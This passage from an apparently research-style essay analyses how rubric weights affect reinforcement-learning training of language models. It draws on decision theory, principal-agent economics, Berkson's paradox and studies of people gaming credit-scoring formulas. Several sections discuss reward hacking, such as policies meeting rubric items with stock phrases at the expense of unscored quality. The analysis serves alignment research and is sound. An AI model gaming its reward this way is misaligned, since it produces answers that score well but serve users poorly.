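In one example on the quarter circle, equal weights explained 12.4% of the variance but kept 89% of the best option's value. The two measures can also rank formulas differently. Suppose the true weights are 0.65 and 0.35. Along the frontier, a formula that uses only the more important attribute has a correlation of 0.93 with the true evaluations, compared with 0.53 for equal weights. But choosing by the single attribute keeps 88% of the best option's value, while choosing by equal weights keeps 96%.

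This happens because the true evaluations rise along most of the arc as the important attribute increases, then peak and fall near the end. The single-attribute formula matches the long rise, which largely determines the correlation, but it keeps rising past the peak and so picks the last option. The equal-weweights formula is inaccurate at both ends of the arc, but it peaks close to the true peak.

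The correlation can also be high when the choice is bad. In the example of eight imaginary cars, Stillwell and Edwards set the true weights at 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Across the four undominated cars, the true totals and the equal-weights totals correlated 0.90. But choosing by equal weights meant taking a car with a true total of 65.1 over one with 78.7, a loss of 17.3%.

The share of value also has a weakness, because it depends on where zero is set. McClelland put zero at the worst score on each attribute, and few choosers would consider an option that bad. For the quarter circle with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, McClelland's derivation gives a random option on the frontier an average value of 0.67. The best option beats that average by 0.12, and the equal-weights option beats it by 0.04. Equal weights therefore deliver 89% of the best option's value but only a third of the attainable improvement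 over a random pick, and reversed weights do worse than a random pick. McClelland left it to users to decide how much loss they could accept, and noted that even 5% might be too much where people's health was at stake.

A large improvement in predictions can also lead to only a small improvement in decisions. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) studied more than 13,000 applications to a large master's program in public policy. Adding GRE scores to GPA substantially improved predictions of first-year grades. When the researchers used the predictions to decide whom to admit, adding GRE scores improved the expected academic results only modestly. Leaving out the GRE gives it a weight of zero, so in this case a large weighting error harmed prediction more than selection.

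### Cars, ammunition and school budgets

The automobile club's scoring system is a real case with known losses. The club rated cars on 11 attributes and set the weights after surveying its members and consulting experts. A car could earn up to 20 points for fuel economy, 15 for interior size and 3 for a small turning circle. The club scaled every attribute so that more was better, but some still conflicted. Acceleration, low noise and crashworthiness, for example, had moderately high negative correlations with fuel economy.

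Newman compared the club's weights with three alternatives. Under the club's weights, the Volvo 164E came first with 68 points. Two schemes that used the importance ranking of the attributes also put the Volvo first. Equal weights put the BMW 530i first, which scored only 59 points under the club's weights. McClelland counted choosing the BMW as a 13% loss. The equal and club weights disagreed on the best car even though they ordered about 88% of all pairs of cars the same way.

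The loss came from a near tie on the equal-weights scale, where the BMW had 87 points and the Volvo 86. Taking the Volvo would have lost about 1% if equal weights were right, while taking the BMW would have lost 13% if the club's weights were right. The Volvo was therefore the safer choice for anyone unsure of the weights. Finding this out requires scoring the leading options under several sets of weights, which takes little work once the ratings exist.

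With few options, losses come in jumps. McClelland's example was a 1976 study by Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, who helped the Denver police choose handgun ammunition. Experts rated 80 bullets on how well they stopped an attacker and how rarely they caused severe injury or death. Only three bullets could score highest under a weighted sum. Two were at the extremes, and the third was in between, with 0.28 for stopping power and 0.86 for avoiding severe injury or death. Equal weights select the third bullet, which is the best choice if the true weight on stopping power is between 0.33 and 0.54. If the true weight is 0.7, that bullet provides only 65% of the attainable value.

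McClelland's school budget example shows how low correlations between attributes can be when options divide a fixed total. A Massachusetts school board was considering six ways to split a budget among language arts, mathematics, science and social studies. The correlations between pairs of programs ranged from −0.96 to 0.73 and averaged −0.33, the lowest average possible for four attributes. If each program's score is the money it gets, equal weights give every allocation the same total, so the board can't use them to choose. McClelland used the example to illustrate the correlations and did not calculate a loss of value.

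Equal weights sometimes identify the best option even when they score the full set less accurately. Stillwell and Edwards rescored seven plans for desegregating the Los Angeles schools, none of which was dominated by another. Scores under equal weights correlated no higher than 0.92 with scores under the weights that school board members had given, while four methods based on ranking the attributes all had correlations of 0.98 or more. Every method, including equal weights, put the same plan first. The advantage of the rank-based methods was in ordering the other plans, which would have mattered if the board had wanted a shortlist.

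### Selecting on a total score

Organizations often select everyone above a cutoff instead of a single winner, so they keep many dominated options. Negative correlations also appear among those selected, without anyone changing their behavior.

In a hypothetical pool of twelve applicants, each gets 1, 2 or 3 for the test and 1, 2 or 3 for grades. Two have 1 on both, two have 2 on both and two have 3 on both. The other six each have a different mixed pair, such as 1 for the test and 3 for grades. Test scores and grades correlate at 0.25 in this pool. A committee adds the two numbers and admits the four applicants with a total of 5 or more. Two of them have 3 on both, one has 3 and 2, and one has 2 and 3. Among these four, the correlation is −0.33, because an applicant with a 2 on one measure could get in only with a 3 on the other.

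The general reason is that selecting on a total removes variation in the total but leaves variation in the balance between its parts. If two cues have equal spreads, their covariance is a quarter of the difference between the variance of their sum and the variance of their difference:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac14\left[\mathrm{Var}(x_1+x_2)-\mathrm{Var}(x_1-x_2)\right]$$

A cutoff on the sum of the two cues shrinks the variance of the sum. For normally distributed scores, it doesn't change the variance of the difference, so the covariance between the cues falls and can turn negative. If the cues correlate 0.5 in the pool, they correlate about 0.04 among the top half, −0.21 among the top fifth and −0.55 among the top hundredth. The correlation among the top fifth is positive only if the correlation in the pool exceeds 0.64.

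This matters for rubric training even before the policy has changed. If scores on two halves of a rubric behaved like these cues, a correlation of 0.5 between them across a GRPO group would drop to nearly zero among the above-average responses that the update reinforces.

Selecting people on a total score also makes good cues look less predictive than they are. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test for the effect*, simulated 1,000 medical school applicants with uncorrelated test scores and school grades, and admitted the top 20% on the sum of the two. Among those admitted, the two cues correlated −0.71. The test's correlation with later success fell from 0.57 among all applicants to 0.37 among those admitted. Most of that drop came from the narrower range of scores in the admitted group. Correcting just for the negative correlation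 between the cues raised the test's correlation with success only to 0.40.

Selection lowers the correlation with success more for the weaker cue. Grades had a true correlation of 0.20 with success in the population used for the simulation. With normally distributed scores, selecting the top 20% changes this to about −0.17. Admitted students with better grades would do slightly worse on average, because many of them got in despite a poor result on the more informative test.

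Dawes made this argument about graduate admissions in 1975. At least one researcher had proposed dropping the GRE because its scores correlated weakly with later success. A blog post, *GRE utility for graduate school and conditioning on the dependent variable*, quotes Dawes's aim of showing that variables used for admission "must have low correlations with future measures of the success of these students". The most sought-after programs can require very high scores and grades, which leaves too little variation in either to predict success. At many other universities, scores and grades correlate negatively among admitted students. Dawes's point also complicates the evidence for the flat maximum effect, because data from people a committee has already selected can understate both a cue's value and its correlation with other cues.

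Statisticians call the general phenomenon Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* (Huber, Cohen and Staub, 2022) gives an example from basketball. Among 540 players in the 2018 season of the National Basketball Association, height had no significant correlation with a standard measure of a player's contribution to wins. Height helps in basketball, but shorter players reach the league only if they are exceptional in other ways.

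Huber and colleagues also simulated ten million applicants with four predictors, one of them a test that measured nothing relevant. When a school admitted the top 10% on the sum of the predictors, the irrelevant test correlated about −0.25 with the three valid ones among those admitted, and students with higher scores on it were less likely to finish their degrees. A negative relationship appeared even when the school rejected only 5% of applicants. A developer who judged rubric items from only high-scoring responses could likewise conclude that an irrelevant item does harm or that a valuable one does nothing.

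## What theory says when the scored party optimizes

Training a policy on a score changes its responses, whereas scoring the cars and bullets in those studies did not change them. Economists have long studied a similar problem in employees whose pay depends on measured results. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward function to drafting a contract, since both require translating a goal into terms that will guide behavior, and those terms don't fully capture the goal.

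### Costs take the place of correlations

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks and earns more when measured results improve. The worker adds effort to each task until the extra pay only just makes up for the extra strain. Effort on a task therefore depends on how much it pays, how quickly the strain grows, and whether work on the other tasks makes that task harder.

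The simplest version has quadratic costs. Let $\mathbf e$ list the effort on each rubric item, $\mathbf w$ the weights, and $\mathbf v$ the true values, meaning how much a unit of effort on each item adds to the quality the designer wants. (This $\mathbf v$ is unrelated to the $v$ in Rozeboom's formula.) The total cost is $\tfrac12\mathbf e^{\top}C\mathbf e$, where the matrix $C$ records how costly each item is and how the items interact. A language model doesn't get tired, so "cost" here stands for how hard it is for training to make responses meet an item more often. The efforts that maximize the weighted total minus the cost are

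$$\mathbf e=C^{-1}\mathbf w$$

If the items don't interact, the effort on each one is its weight divided by its cost. An item with a cost of 9 gets one-ninth as much effort as an equally weighted item with a cost of 1.

These efforts produce a true value of $\mathbf v^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf w$. Doubling every weight would double the efforts, so a fair test of the weights holds the total cost fixed. At any given cost, the best efforts are proportional to $C^{-1}\mathbf v$, and the weights $\mathbf w$ achieve this share of the best value:

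$$\text{share}=\frac{\mathbf v^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf w}{\sqrt{\left(\mathbf w^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf w\right)\left(\mathbf v^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf v\right)}}$$

The correlation between two composites on fixed data has the same form, with the correlation matrix of the cues in place of $C^{-1}$. A flat maximum is therefore possible under optimization too, but whether one occurs depends on the item costs in $C$, not on the correlations among items in old responses.

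When the weights are proportional to the true values, the share is 100% whatever the costs are. Costs affect only how much is lost when the weights are wrong. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, proved a version of this for workers who find some tasks easier than others. Thiele built on George Baker's 2002 measure of how distorted a performance measure is, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists, one of each task's effect on the employer's payoff and the other of its effect on the measured score. If all items cost the same and don't interact, the share is this cosine. The combinations a policy can reach at a given cost then form McClelland's quarter circle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, and the losses are the ones McClelland calculated.

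The result changes when items interact. *Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of economics lecture notes, describes two equally hard tasks and a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1 that measures how they interact. Work on one task makes the other harder if $\theta$ is positive (the tasks are substitutes) and easier if it is negative (they are complements). Effort on the first task is proportional to $w_1-\theta w_2$. Under these assumptions, the share formula becomes the two-cue formula with $-\theta$ in place of the correlation $r$.

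Suppose the first item is worth three times as much as the second, but the designer weights them equally. The resulting policy achieves 96% of the best value if $\theta$ is −0.5, 89% if $\theta$ is 0 (the items don't interact), and 83% if $\theta$ is 0.3. When $\theta$ is above one third, the best policy ignores the second item. At $\theta=0.9$, equal weights achieve 68% of the best value, and weighting the second item three times as much as the first achieves 33%.

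Complementary items therefore make the result of optimization less sensitive to the weights, just as positively correlated cues make predictions less sensitive to them. But a positive correlation in old responses, like the one between judging a fever's urgency and mentioning fluids, doesn't show that work on one item makes the other easier to improve.

### Nine worthless items and one valuable one

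An invented rubric shows how far prediction and optimization can diverge. Nine of its items are worth nothing and take one unit of effort each to satisfy. The tenth is valuable and takes nine units. The items don't interact, and the designer gives each a weight of 1.

On a fixed set of responses in which every pair of items correlates 0.5, the total score correlates 0.74 with the valuable item. That is the lowest correlation for ten such cues, and it is still a respectable prediction. But when a policy optimizes the total, each worthless item gets one unit of effort and the valuable item gets a ninth of a unit. The policy produces 11% of the value that the same total effort could have produced if put entirely into the valuable item.

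In a second version of the rubric, the low-effort items are slightly harmful, and each unit of effort on one reduces quality by 0.05. These could be, for example, disclaimers that make an answer longer and harder to use. The last column of the table compares the policy's value with what it would get if the same effort went into the valuable item alone.

| Cheap items | Weight of the valuable item | Correlation with true value on fixed responses | Value under optimization |
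|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 1 | 0.74 | 11% |
| Worthless | 3 | 0.83 | 32% |
| Slightly harmful | 1 | 0.50 | −34% |
| Slightly harmful | 3 | 0.62 | −11% |

In the third row, the total score still correlates 0.50 with true value on the old responses, but optimizing it does net harm. A weight of just over 4 on the valuable item would bring true value above zero.

Tripling the valuable item's weight hardly changes how well the score predicts, but it nearly triples the value achieved by optimizing the score. If the easy items are worthless and the valuable item has weight $w$, the share of the value achieved is $w/\sqrt{81+w^2}$, so reaching 90% requires a weight of almost 19. A physician who labeled this item "essential" and the others "optional" under Gunjal and colleagues' scheme would give it a little over three times the weight of each of the others, which achieves about 35%.

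The losses are this large because the low-cost items are worthless. Differences in cost alone cause much smaller losses. Suppose the hand-set labels in the ten-item rubric are the true values, and each of the three essential items costs 9 while the other seven cost 1 each. Equal weights then achieve 94% of the best value, almost the same as when all the costs are equal.

That 94% is less reassuring than it looks, because both sets of weights lead the model to mostly neglect the essential items. Each essential item gets 0.11 units of effort under either the hand-set or the equal weights, while each pitfall gets 0.9 under the hand-set weights. When quality is a plain sum, the essential items add too little for the effort they take. If an answer that misjudges an emergency is worthless whatever else it contains, quality isn't a sum, and the model's "best value" is the wrong benchmark.

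Thiele's model also lets the employer choose how strong the incentives are and subtracts the worker's costs from the payoff. If neither party minds risk, the weights then achieve a share of the best possible profit equal to the square of the share in the formula. In the first row of the table, equal weights achieve only 1.2% of the best possible profit, and tripling the valuable item's weight raises this to 10%. In the two rows with harmful items, the best incentive strength is zero, which for a rubric would mean not training on it.

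### When items reward the wrong kind of effort

Reweighting works in the example because effort on the valuable item produces value. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) studies cases where the evaluator can't tell how someone earned a score. In the main example, a teacher grades students on a test and homework. A student can study, which raises both marks, cheat on the test, or copy the homework.

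In one of their cases, an hour of studying adds 2 points to both the test and homework marks, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. Suppose marks rise in proportion to the hours spent, and the test counts for a share $p$ of the grade. Each hour of studying then adds 2 points to the grade for any $p$, while cheating adds $3p$ and copying adds $3(1-p)$. Studying raises the grade fastest when $p$ is between one third and two thirds, so changing the weights within that range doesn't change the student's behavior. But at $p=0.7$, cheating adds 2.1 points an hour, and a student who cares only about the grade stops studying. Equal weights are safe here, but a teacher who gives the test more weight because it matters more can do serious harm.

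If an hour of studying adds only 1 point to each mark, no weights will get the student to study, because 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying add the same points and leave 20 minutes to spare. Grading on the lower of the two marks wouldn't help either, since an hour split evenly between cheating and copying adds 1.5 points to each.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle. If a student can't replace studying with less time spent on other things, some weighted sum of the marks makes studying the best choice. If any rule that never lowers the score for a higher mark can get students to study, so can some weighted sum. This supports additive aggregation, but only to a limited extent. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but finding them may require knowing how much each activity raises each mark. It also assumes that the student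 knows the rule and responds to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to people who only want to pass, face more general effort costs and may not fully understand how the evaluator judges them.

A rubric has the same weakness if a policy can satisfy items with stock phrases. Good medical reasoning might raise the chance of meeting twenty items at once, while a stock phrase might raise the chance of meeting one. Reasoning can still be the best strategy even if a phrase is the easier way to meet any single item. But once producing phrases for all twenty takes little enough effort, reweighting can't make reasoning the best strategy again, and the designer has to change the items or the judge.

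Adding weight to an important item can backfire if the item is easy to fake. *Misaligned Agents* (2026) argues this about managers who allocate a firm's resources. Incentive pay draws resources toward activities the firm measures well, but raising the reward for poorly measured ones makes gaming worse. The paper instead considers the choice of manager as a remedy.

Holmstrom and Milgrom considered the harder case in which nothing measures a valuable activity. In their example, tests measure how well teachers teach basic skills but not how well they teach higher-order thinking. If the tests have no measurement error, the best incentive for basic skills is

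$$w_1=v_1-v_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $v_1$ is the value of teaching basic skills and $v_2$ is the value of teaching higher-order thinking. The fraction measures how far effort on basic skills displaces effort on thinking. If the two are equally valuable and the fraction is 0.5, the incentive should be half the value of teaching basic skills. If thinking is worth three times as much, with the same fraction, the formula gives a negative incentive, so even a small reward for test results does harm.

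Weights should match true values only if the rubric covers everything valuable. An item that crowds out something unscored should get less weight than its own importance suggests. Experts who rate items only by importance don't make this correction. To make it, they would need to know how much pursuing each item takes away from what the rubric leaves out.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found cases where it is best to offer no incentive. In one, a homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful and courteous. In their model, the job is worthless without care, and the contractor is willing to do a moderate amount of work for a fixed fee and to divide that effort as the homeowner likes. Any bonus for speed shifts all of the contractor's attention to speed, so a fixed fee is best. The result depends on the contractor doing some careful work without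 a bonus. A pretrained language model meets a similar condition if its answers already have some of the quality that the rubric doesn't measure.

### When one response can meet every item

In the effort model, more effort on an item always earns more points, but a rubric item's points can be earned only once. Mentioning fluids five times earns no more than mentioning them once. The best argument that the weights don't matter in training relies on this difference.

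With positive weights, a weighted sum of verdicts is largest when every verdict is 1. If some response meets every item, all sets of positive weights have the same optimum, because that response gets the maximum reward and any response that misses an item gets less. This holds even if the items are uncorrelated and the weights are wrong by a factor of 100. The fever rubric is an example, since a response of a few sentences can meet all four of its items.

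Suppose each item in the ten-item example has a ceiling, so that one unit of effort fully satisfies it, and optimization pressure starts low and rises. Under equal weights, the policy satisfies the nine easy items when the pressure reaches 1 and the valuable item when it reaches 9. If the valuable item has triple weight, the policy satisfies it at a pressure of 3, when the equal-weights policy has achieved only a third of that item's value. Beyond 9, the two policies are identical. The weights therefore affect when the policy learns each item, which matters if training stops early.

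The penalty for drifting from the reference model has a similar effect. Under the objective that Shan and Shao give, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the reference model meets the valuable item 5% of the time, independently of the others. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy meets it 13% of the time under equal weights and 39% under triple weight. At $\beta=0.01$, it meets the item more than 99% of the time under both weightings.

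The argument fails if the policy can't produce a response that meets every item, for example because length is limited. Suppose the valuable item takes nine lines, each of the other nine items takes one, and the response can have only nine lines. The policy then includes the valuable item only if its weight exceeds the other nine weights combined. Under equal weights the policy leaves it out, and tripling its weight doesn't change that. Limited ability has the same effect. If the policy can't yet judge urgency reliably, training may have to improve its performance on other items instead, and the weights help determine which ones.

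Items can also conflict. One item may reward a brief answer and another a list of every plausible diagnosis, or one may reward a confident recommendation and another a full account of the uncertainty. Changing the weights then shifts the policy from satisfying one item to satisfying the other, as it did for options on McClelland's frontier.

Meeting every item can also harm something the rubric doesn't score. In the example where the easy items are slightly harmful, a policy that satisfies all ten items has a value of 0.55, while one that satisfies only the valuable item has a value of 1. Every set of positive weights leads to the same policy and the same loss. This fits the first claim of the flat maximum effect, that the weights are irrelevant, but contradicts the second, because the result is far from the best attainable. Even without such harm, many responses can earn full marks, and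 the weights can't make the policy choose the best of them.

### Which reward functions are safe to optimize

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) study when improving a *proxy* reward, the one used in training, can reduce the *true* reward, the one the designer cares about. They call the two reward functions hackable if at least one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

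Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives each room a value of 1. This proxy is safe if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, than for cleaning the kitchen alone.

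By this test, equal weights are hackable for the rubric with hand-set labels if those labels are the true values. Two optional items are together worth 0.6, less than the 1.0 for one essential item, but equal weights score the optional pair higher. Skalse and colleagues stress, however, that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, a robot with time to clean all three rooms will do so under any positive values.

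The safe case also depends on the robot behaving predictably. Suppose instead that it can clean a room with some probability, and the kitchen is again worth 2. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 2. One that always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom 10% of the time has a higher proxy score of 1.1 but a lower true value of 1.15. Language models choose their words with some randomness, so the random case applies to them.

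Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this example. If the policies under consideration include every small variation around some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions is constant. This is because a policy's average reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions point in even slightly different directions, some small change will raise one and lower the other. The same problem arises when considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic.

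The average score on a rubric is also linear, because it is the weighted sum of the rates at which the policy meets each item. If those rates can vary freely, any error in the relative weights makes the rubric hackable. But this definition of hackable treats an error of 1% and an error of 1,000% alike, and it counts pairs of policies that training would never encounter. Its authors call it arguably too strict. They also assumed that the number of situations and actions is finite and that rewards depend only on the current situation and action.

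Under their second theorem, which is more encouraging, any finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in this theorem by requiring that the frequencies with which the policies take each action not all lie on one line. If they do, a linear function can only rank the policies in one order, rank them in the reverse order or treat them all the same. The 2026 paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, but finds no counterpart to the encouraging theorem for them.

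### How far a policy can safely move

The size of an error in the weights matters more in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023). The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function is a direction in this space, and the difference between the proxy and the true reward is the angle between their directions.

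If the angle is less than 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward at first. When the policy hits a face, training continues along it in whatever direction still raises the proxy. The true reward can then start to fall, although neither reward function has changed. A smaller angle makes a fall less likely, but each further face the policy hits could cause one.

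The researchers tested this on small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent crosses one square at a time. They randomly generated a true reward and a second reward, then blended the two into ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. They trained policies on each proxy with different amounts of optimization pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell after an initial rise. Since the rewards were random, that figure isn't an estimate of how often expert-written rubrics fail.

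Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop training. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$ (which here does not mean the interaction between tasks), a training step can reduce the true reward only if it points more than $90^\circ-\theta$ away from the proxy. The rule is therefore to stop once the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times the largest gain possible. In the experiments this prevented every drop in true reward, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires a reliable upper limit on the angle.

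The angles for the two invented rubrics can be calculated by treating the rate at which a policy meets each item as one coordinate. In one rubric, equal weights are 19 degrees from the hand-set labels, so training could continue until the proxy's gain fell to 32% of its maximum. In the rubric with one valuable item, equal weights are 72 degrees from the true values, and training would have to stop when the gain fell to 95% of its maximum, almost as soon as it met any obstacle. Tripling the valuable item's weight reduces the angle to 45 degrees. The angle depends on the weights and true values, and an angle of 72 degrees could not be inferred from the correlation of 0.74 in a set of old responses.

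Designers are more likely to know the correlation than the angle. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) uses the correlation to define reward hacking. As restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the definition has two conditions: the proxy correlates with the true reward over the behavior of a reference policy, and the policy that maximizes the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is much less strict than the definition of Skalse and colleagues, since a policy that loses some true reward late in training but still beats its starting point doesn't count as hacking. The 2025 paper proves that, under its assumptions, the proxy it repairs with feedback can't be hacked in this sense.

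A short calculation shows how long a correlation guarantees improvement. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the reference policy's responses, and let $g$ be the new policy's gain on the proxy, in standard deviations. For each response, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the reference policy. The standard deviation of these ratios over the reference policy's responses, $D$, measures how far the policy has moved. The true reward is certain to have improved only if

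$$\frac{g}{D}>\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

A correlation is the cosine of an angle, so the right-hand side is the sine of that angle, and the condition has the same form as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues. Here, though, distances and angles depend on which responses the reference policy tends to produce.

To see what the condition allows, suppose the new policy produces only the reference policy's highest-scoring responses, and proxy scores follow a normal distribution. The first correlation in the table comes from the example with nine worthless items. The other two are the correlations between scores with hand-set weights and scores with equal weights, when items are uncorrelated and when they correlate at 0.5.

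| Correlation in the reference policy's responses | Guarantee ends when the policy keeps only the top |
|---|---|
| 0.74 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.2% |

These limits describe the worst case, in which the relation between the proxy and the true reward is positive overall but reverses among the highest scores. If the relation is linear, selecting the top 0.2% improves the true reward at any positive correlation. The correlation alone can't distinguish these cases, because few of the original responses score that high. Unlike selection, training can also make the policy often write responses that the reference policy almost never wrote. $D$ is then very large, and even a correlation of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

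### Qualities the reward leaves out

A proxy can also omit something valuable. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, where a person values several attributes but the reward includes only some of them. The paper identifies conditions under which optimizing any fixed, incomplete reward eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off, whatever the starting point. Skalse and colleagues describe those conditions as diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs. Each further improvement in a rewarded attribute is worth less to the person and takes more away from the omitted attributes.

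The result covers any fixed, incomplete reward, so it applies however the designer weights the included attributes. Within this model, better weights can change how quickly the unrewarded attributes deteriorate but can't prevent them from deteriorating.

Unlike this model, a rubric caps the score for each item. Once a policy meets every item, it gains nothing by sacrificing more of the unscored qualities, so the damage can stop. The damage may continue if some items conflict or are too difficult for the policy to meet, or if a judge gives partial credit that a longer answer can always increase. The loss is also limited if the worst possible answer is merely useless, but bad medical advice can cause harm.

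Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the person change the reward at regular intervals as the state of the world changes. With a rubric, the person would read the policy's new responses during training and add items for whatever has gotten worse.

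## People scored by a formula they know

Economists and health researchers have measured how people respond to weighted scores. In an experiment in Kenya, phone users earned money by raising a score that an app computed from their phone use. In a British scheme, family doctors' practices earned money for meeting a long list of targets. Both schemes gave people a reason to do whatever raised their score, and training similarly adjusts a model in whatever way raises its score.

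### Paying phone users to look rich

Some Kenyan lenders set loan limits with apps that compute a credit score from how applicants use their phones. Borrowers learn which habits raise their limits. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's formula, then took $30,000 in a day. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built an app like these lenders' apps. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, and the app recorded over 1,000 features of each person's phone use, such as the number of calls made in a week.

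Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the researchers paid people according to a predicted characteristic, such as income, that a survey had already measured. In control weeks, participants received a flat payment, so they had no reason to change their habits. In other weeks, the researchers paid each participant for one randomly chosen type of action at a random rate, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call.

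The researchers used these payments to estimate how hard each feature was to change. They assumed, as in the quadratic effort model, that a feature moves by its weight divided by its cost. They estimated a cost of 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. At one cent per action, an average participant would therefore send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change any feature as someone at the 10th.

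In the last stage, participants could earn rewards such as up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner". The researchers randomly assigned each person one of two formulas, each using at most three features. The ordinary formula had the weights that best predicted the characteristic from normal behavior. The adjusted formula had the weights that should predict best after people respond to them. For income, the ordinary formula paid 0.63 cents per call made, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.07 cents per text received. The adjusted formula kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for texts to 0.11 cents, and replaced texts received with a deduction for evening texts.

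A second random assignment determined whether participants saw the formula. The table gives the typical error in dollars, pooled over all characteristics. This is the root mean squared difference between what a formula paid people and the payment their true characteristics warranted. Each cell in the last two rows covers roughly 1,250 to 1,340 weekly results.

| Condition | Ordinary weights | Adjusted weights |
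|---|---|---|
| Control weeks, no reward for changing | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

On normal behavior, the adjusted weights were 2% worse, as one would expect from the flat maximum effect. Once people could see the formula, the adjusted weights were 11% better. The choice of weights therefore mattered several times more after people responded to the formula, and the ranking reversed. The standard errors in the bottom row are 0.17 and 0.13, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, however, the errors with the formula disclosed were 3.68 and 3.48, with standard errors of about 0.2, so there was no clear difference.

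Participants also gamed the ordinary formula much less than the researchers' model predicted. Based on how people responded to payments for single actions, the model predicted an error of 7.78 under disclosure, but the actual error was 4.64. This may be partly because a formula with three features is harder to follow than a payment for one action. When the formula was secret, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the rewarded direction. Disclosure raised this to 75%.

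The results probably overstate the damage for a typical characteristic. According to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the researchers chose characteristics partly because the two formulas differed enough to compare. This favors characteristics sensitive to gaming.

False reporting can't explain the rise in error after disclosure, because the app recorded phone use directly. Missing features limited accuracy from the start. A regression on ten features explained under 3% of the variance in income, so the income formula was little better than paying everyone the same amount. But the same features were missing before and after disclosure, so the rise in error came from using weights fitted to normal behavior after behavior had changed. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from reweighting features and how much from swapping one feature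 for another.

### When to lower the weight of an easy feature

If every participant had sent 11 fewer texts, the researchers could have corrected the payments by changing the formula's constant. Gaming damages prediction when people do it to different degrees, because the score then reflects gaming ability as well as the characteristic of interest. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analyze this case. A person's natural behavior is $\eta$, which is also what the designer wants to know, and gaming ability is $\gamma$. If the designer puts a weight of $\beta$ on the observed behavior $x$, the person shifts it in proportion to that weight:

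$$x=\eta+\beta\gamma$$

Suppose natural behavior has variance 1 and gaming ability is unrelated to it, with variance $s^2$. With the best constant, the designer's average squared error is

$$(1-\beta)^2+s^2\beta^4$$

The first term is the error from using too little of the information, and the second is the error from gaming. Before anyone games the score, the best weight is 1 and the error is zero. If $s^2=0.87$, keeping the weight at 1 once people game the score gives an error of 0.87, hardly better than the error of 1 from giving the behavior no weight.

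A designer could refit the weight to the new data, let people respond, and refit again. In this example, the weight settles at 0.7, with an error of 0.30. Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the designer should set the weight even lower, here to about 0.6, where the error is 0.27. Since 0.7 is the best weight for the current data, a small cut from there barely worsens the fit, but it reduces gaming. The error is about 0.30 or less for any weight between 0.5 and 0.7, so there is a flat maximum here too, but it lies well below the best weight for the original data.

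The designer has to commit to the lower weight, because once people have adjusted to 0.6, a regression on their new behavior gives a weight of roughly 0.75, and using that weight brings the gaming back. Repeated refitting can also fail to converge. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, the weight on an easily changed feature alternated between about 3 and about 0 for a thousand rounds. Ordinary weights had a squared error of 0.25 on the original data and 4,198 once people responded. Adjusted weights reduced the error after the response to 6.9, but guessing the average for everyone would have given an error of about 10.

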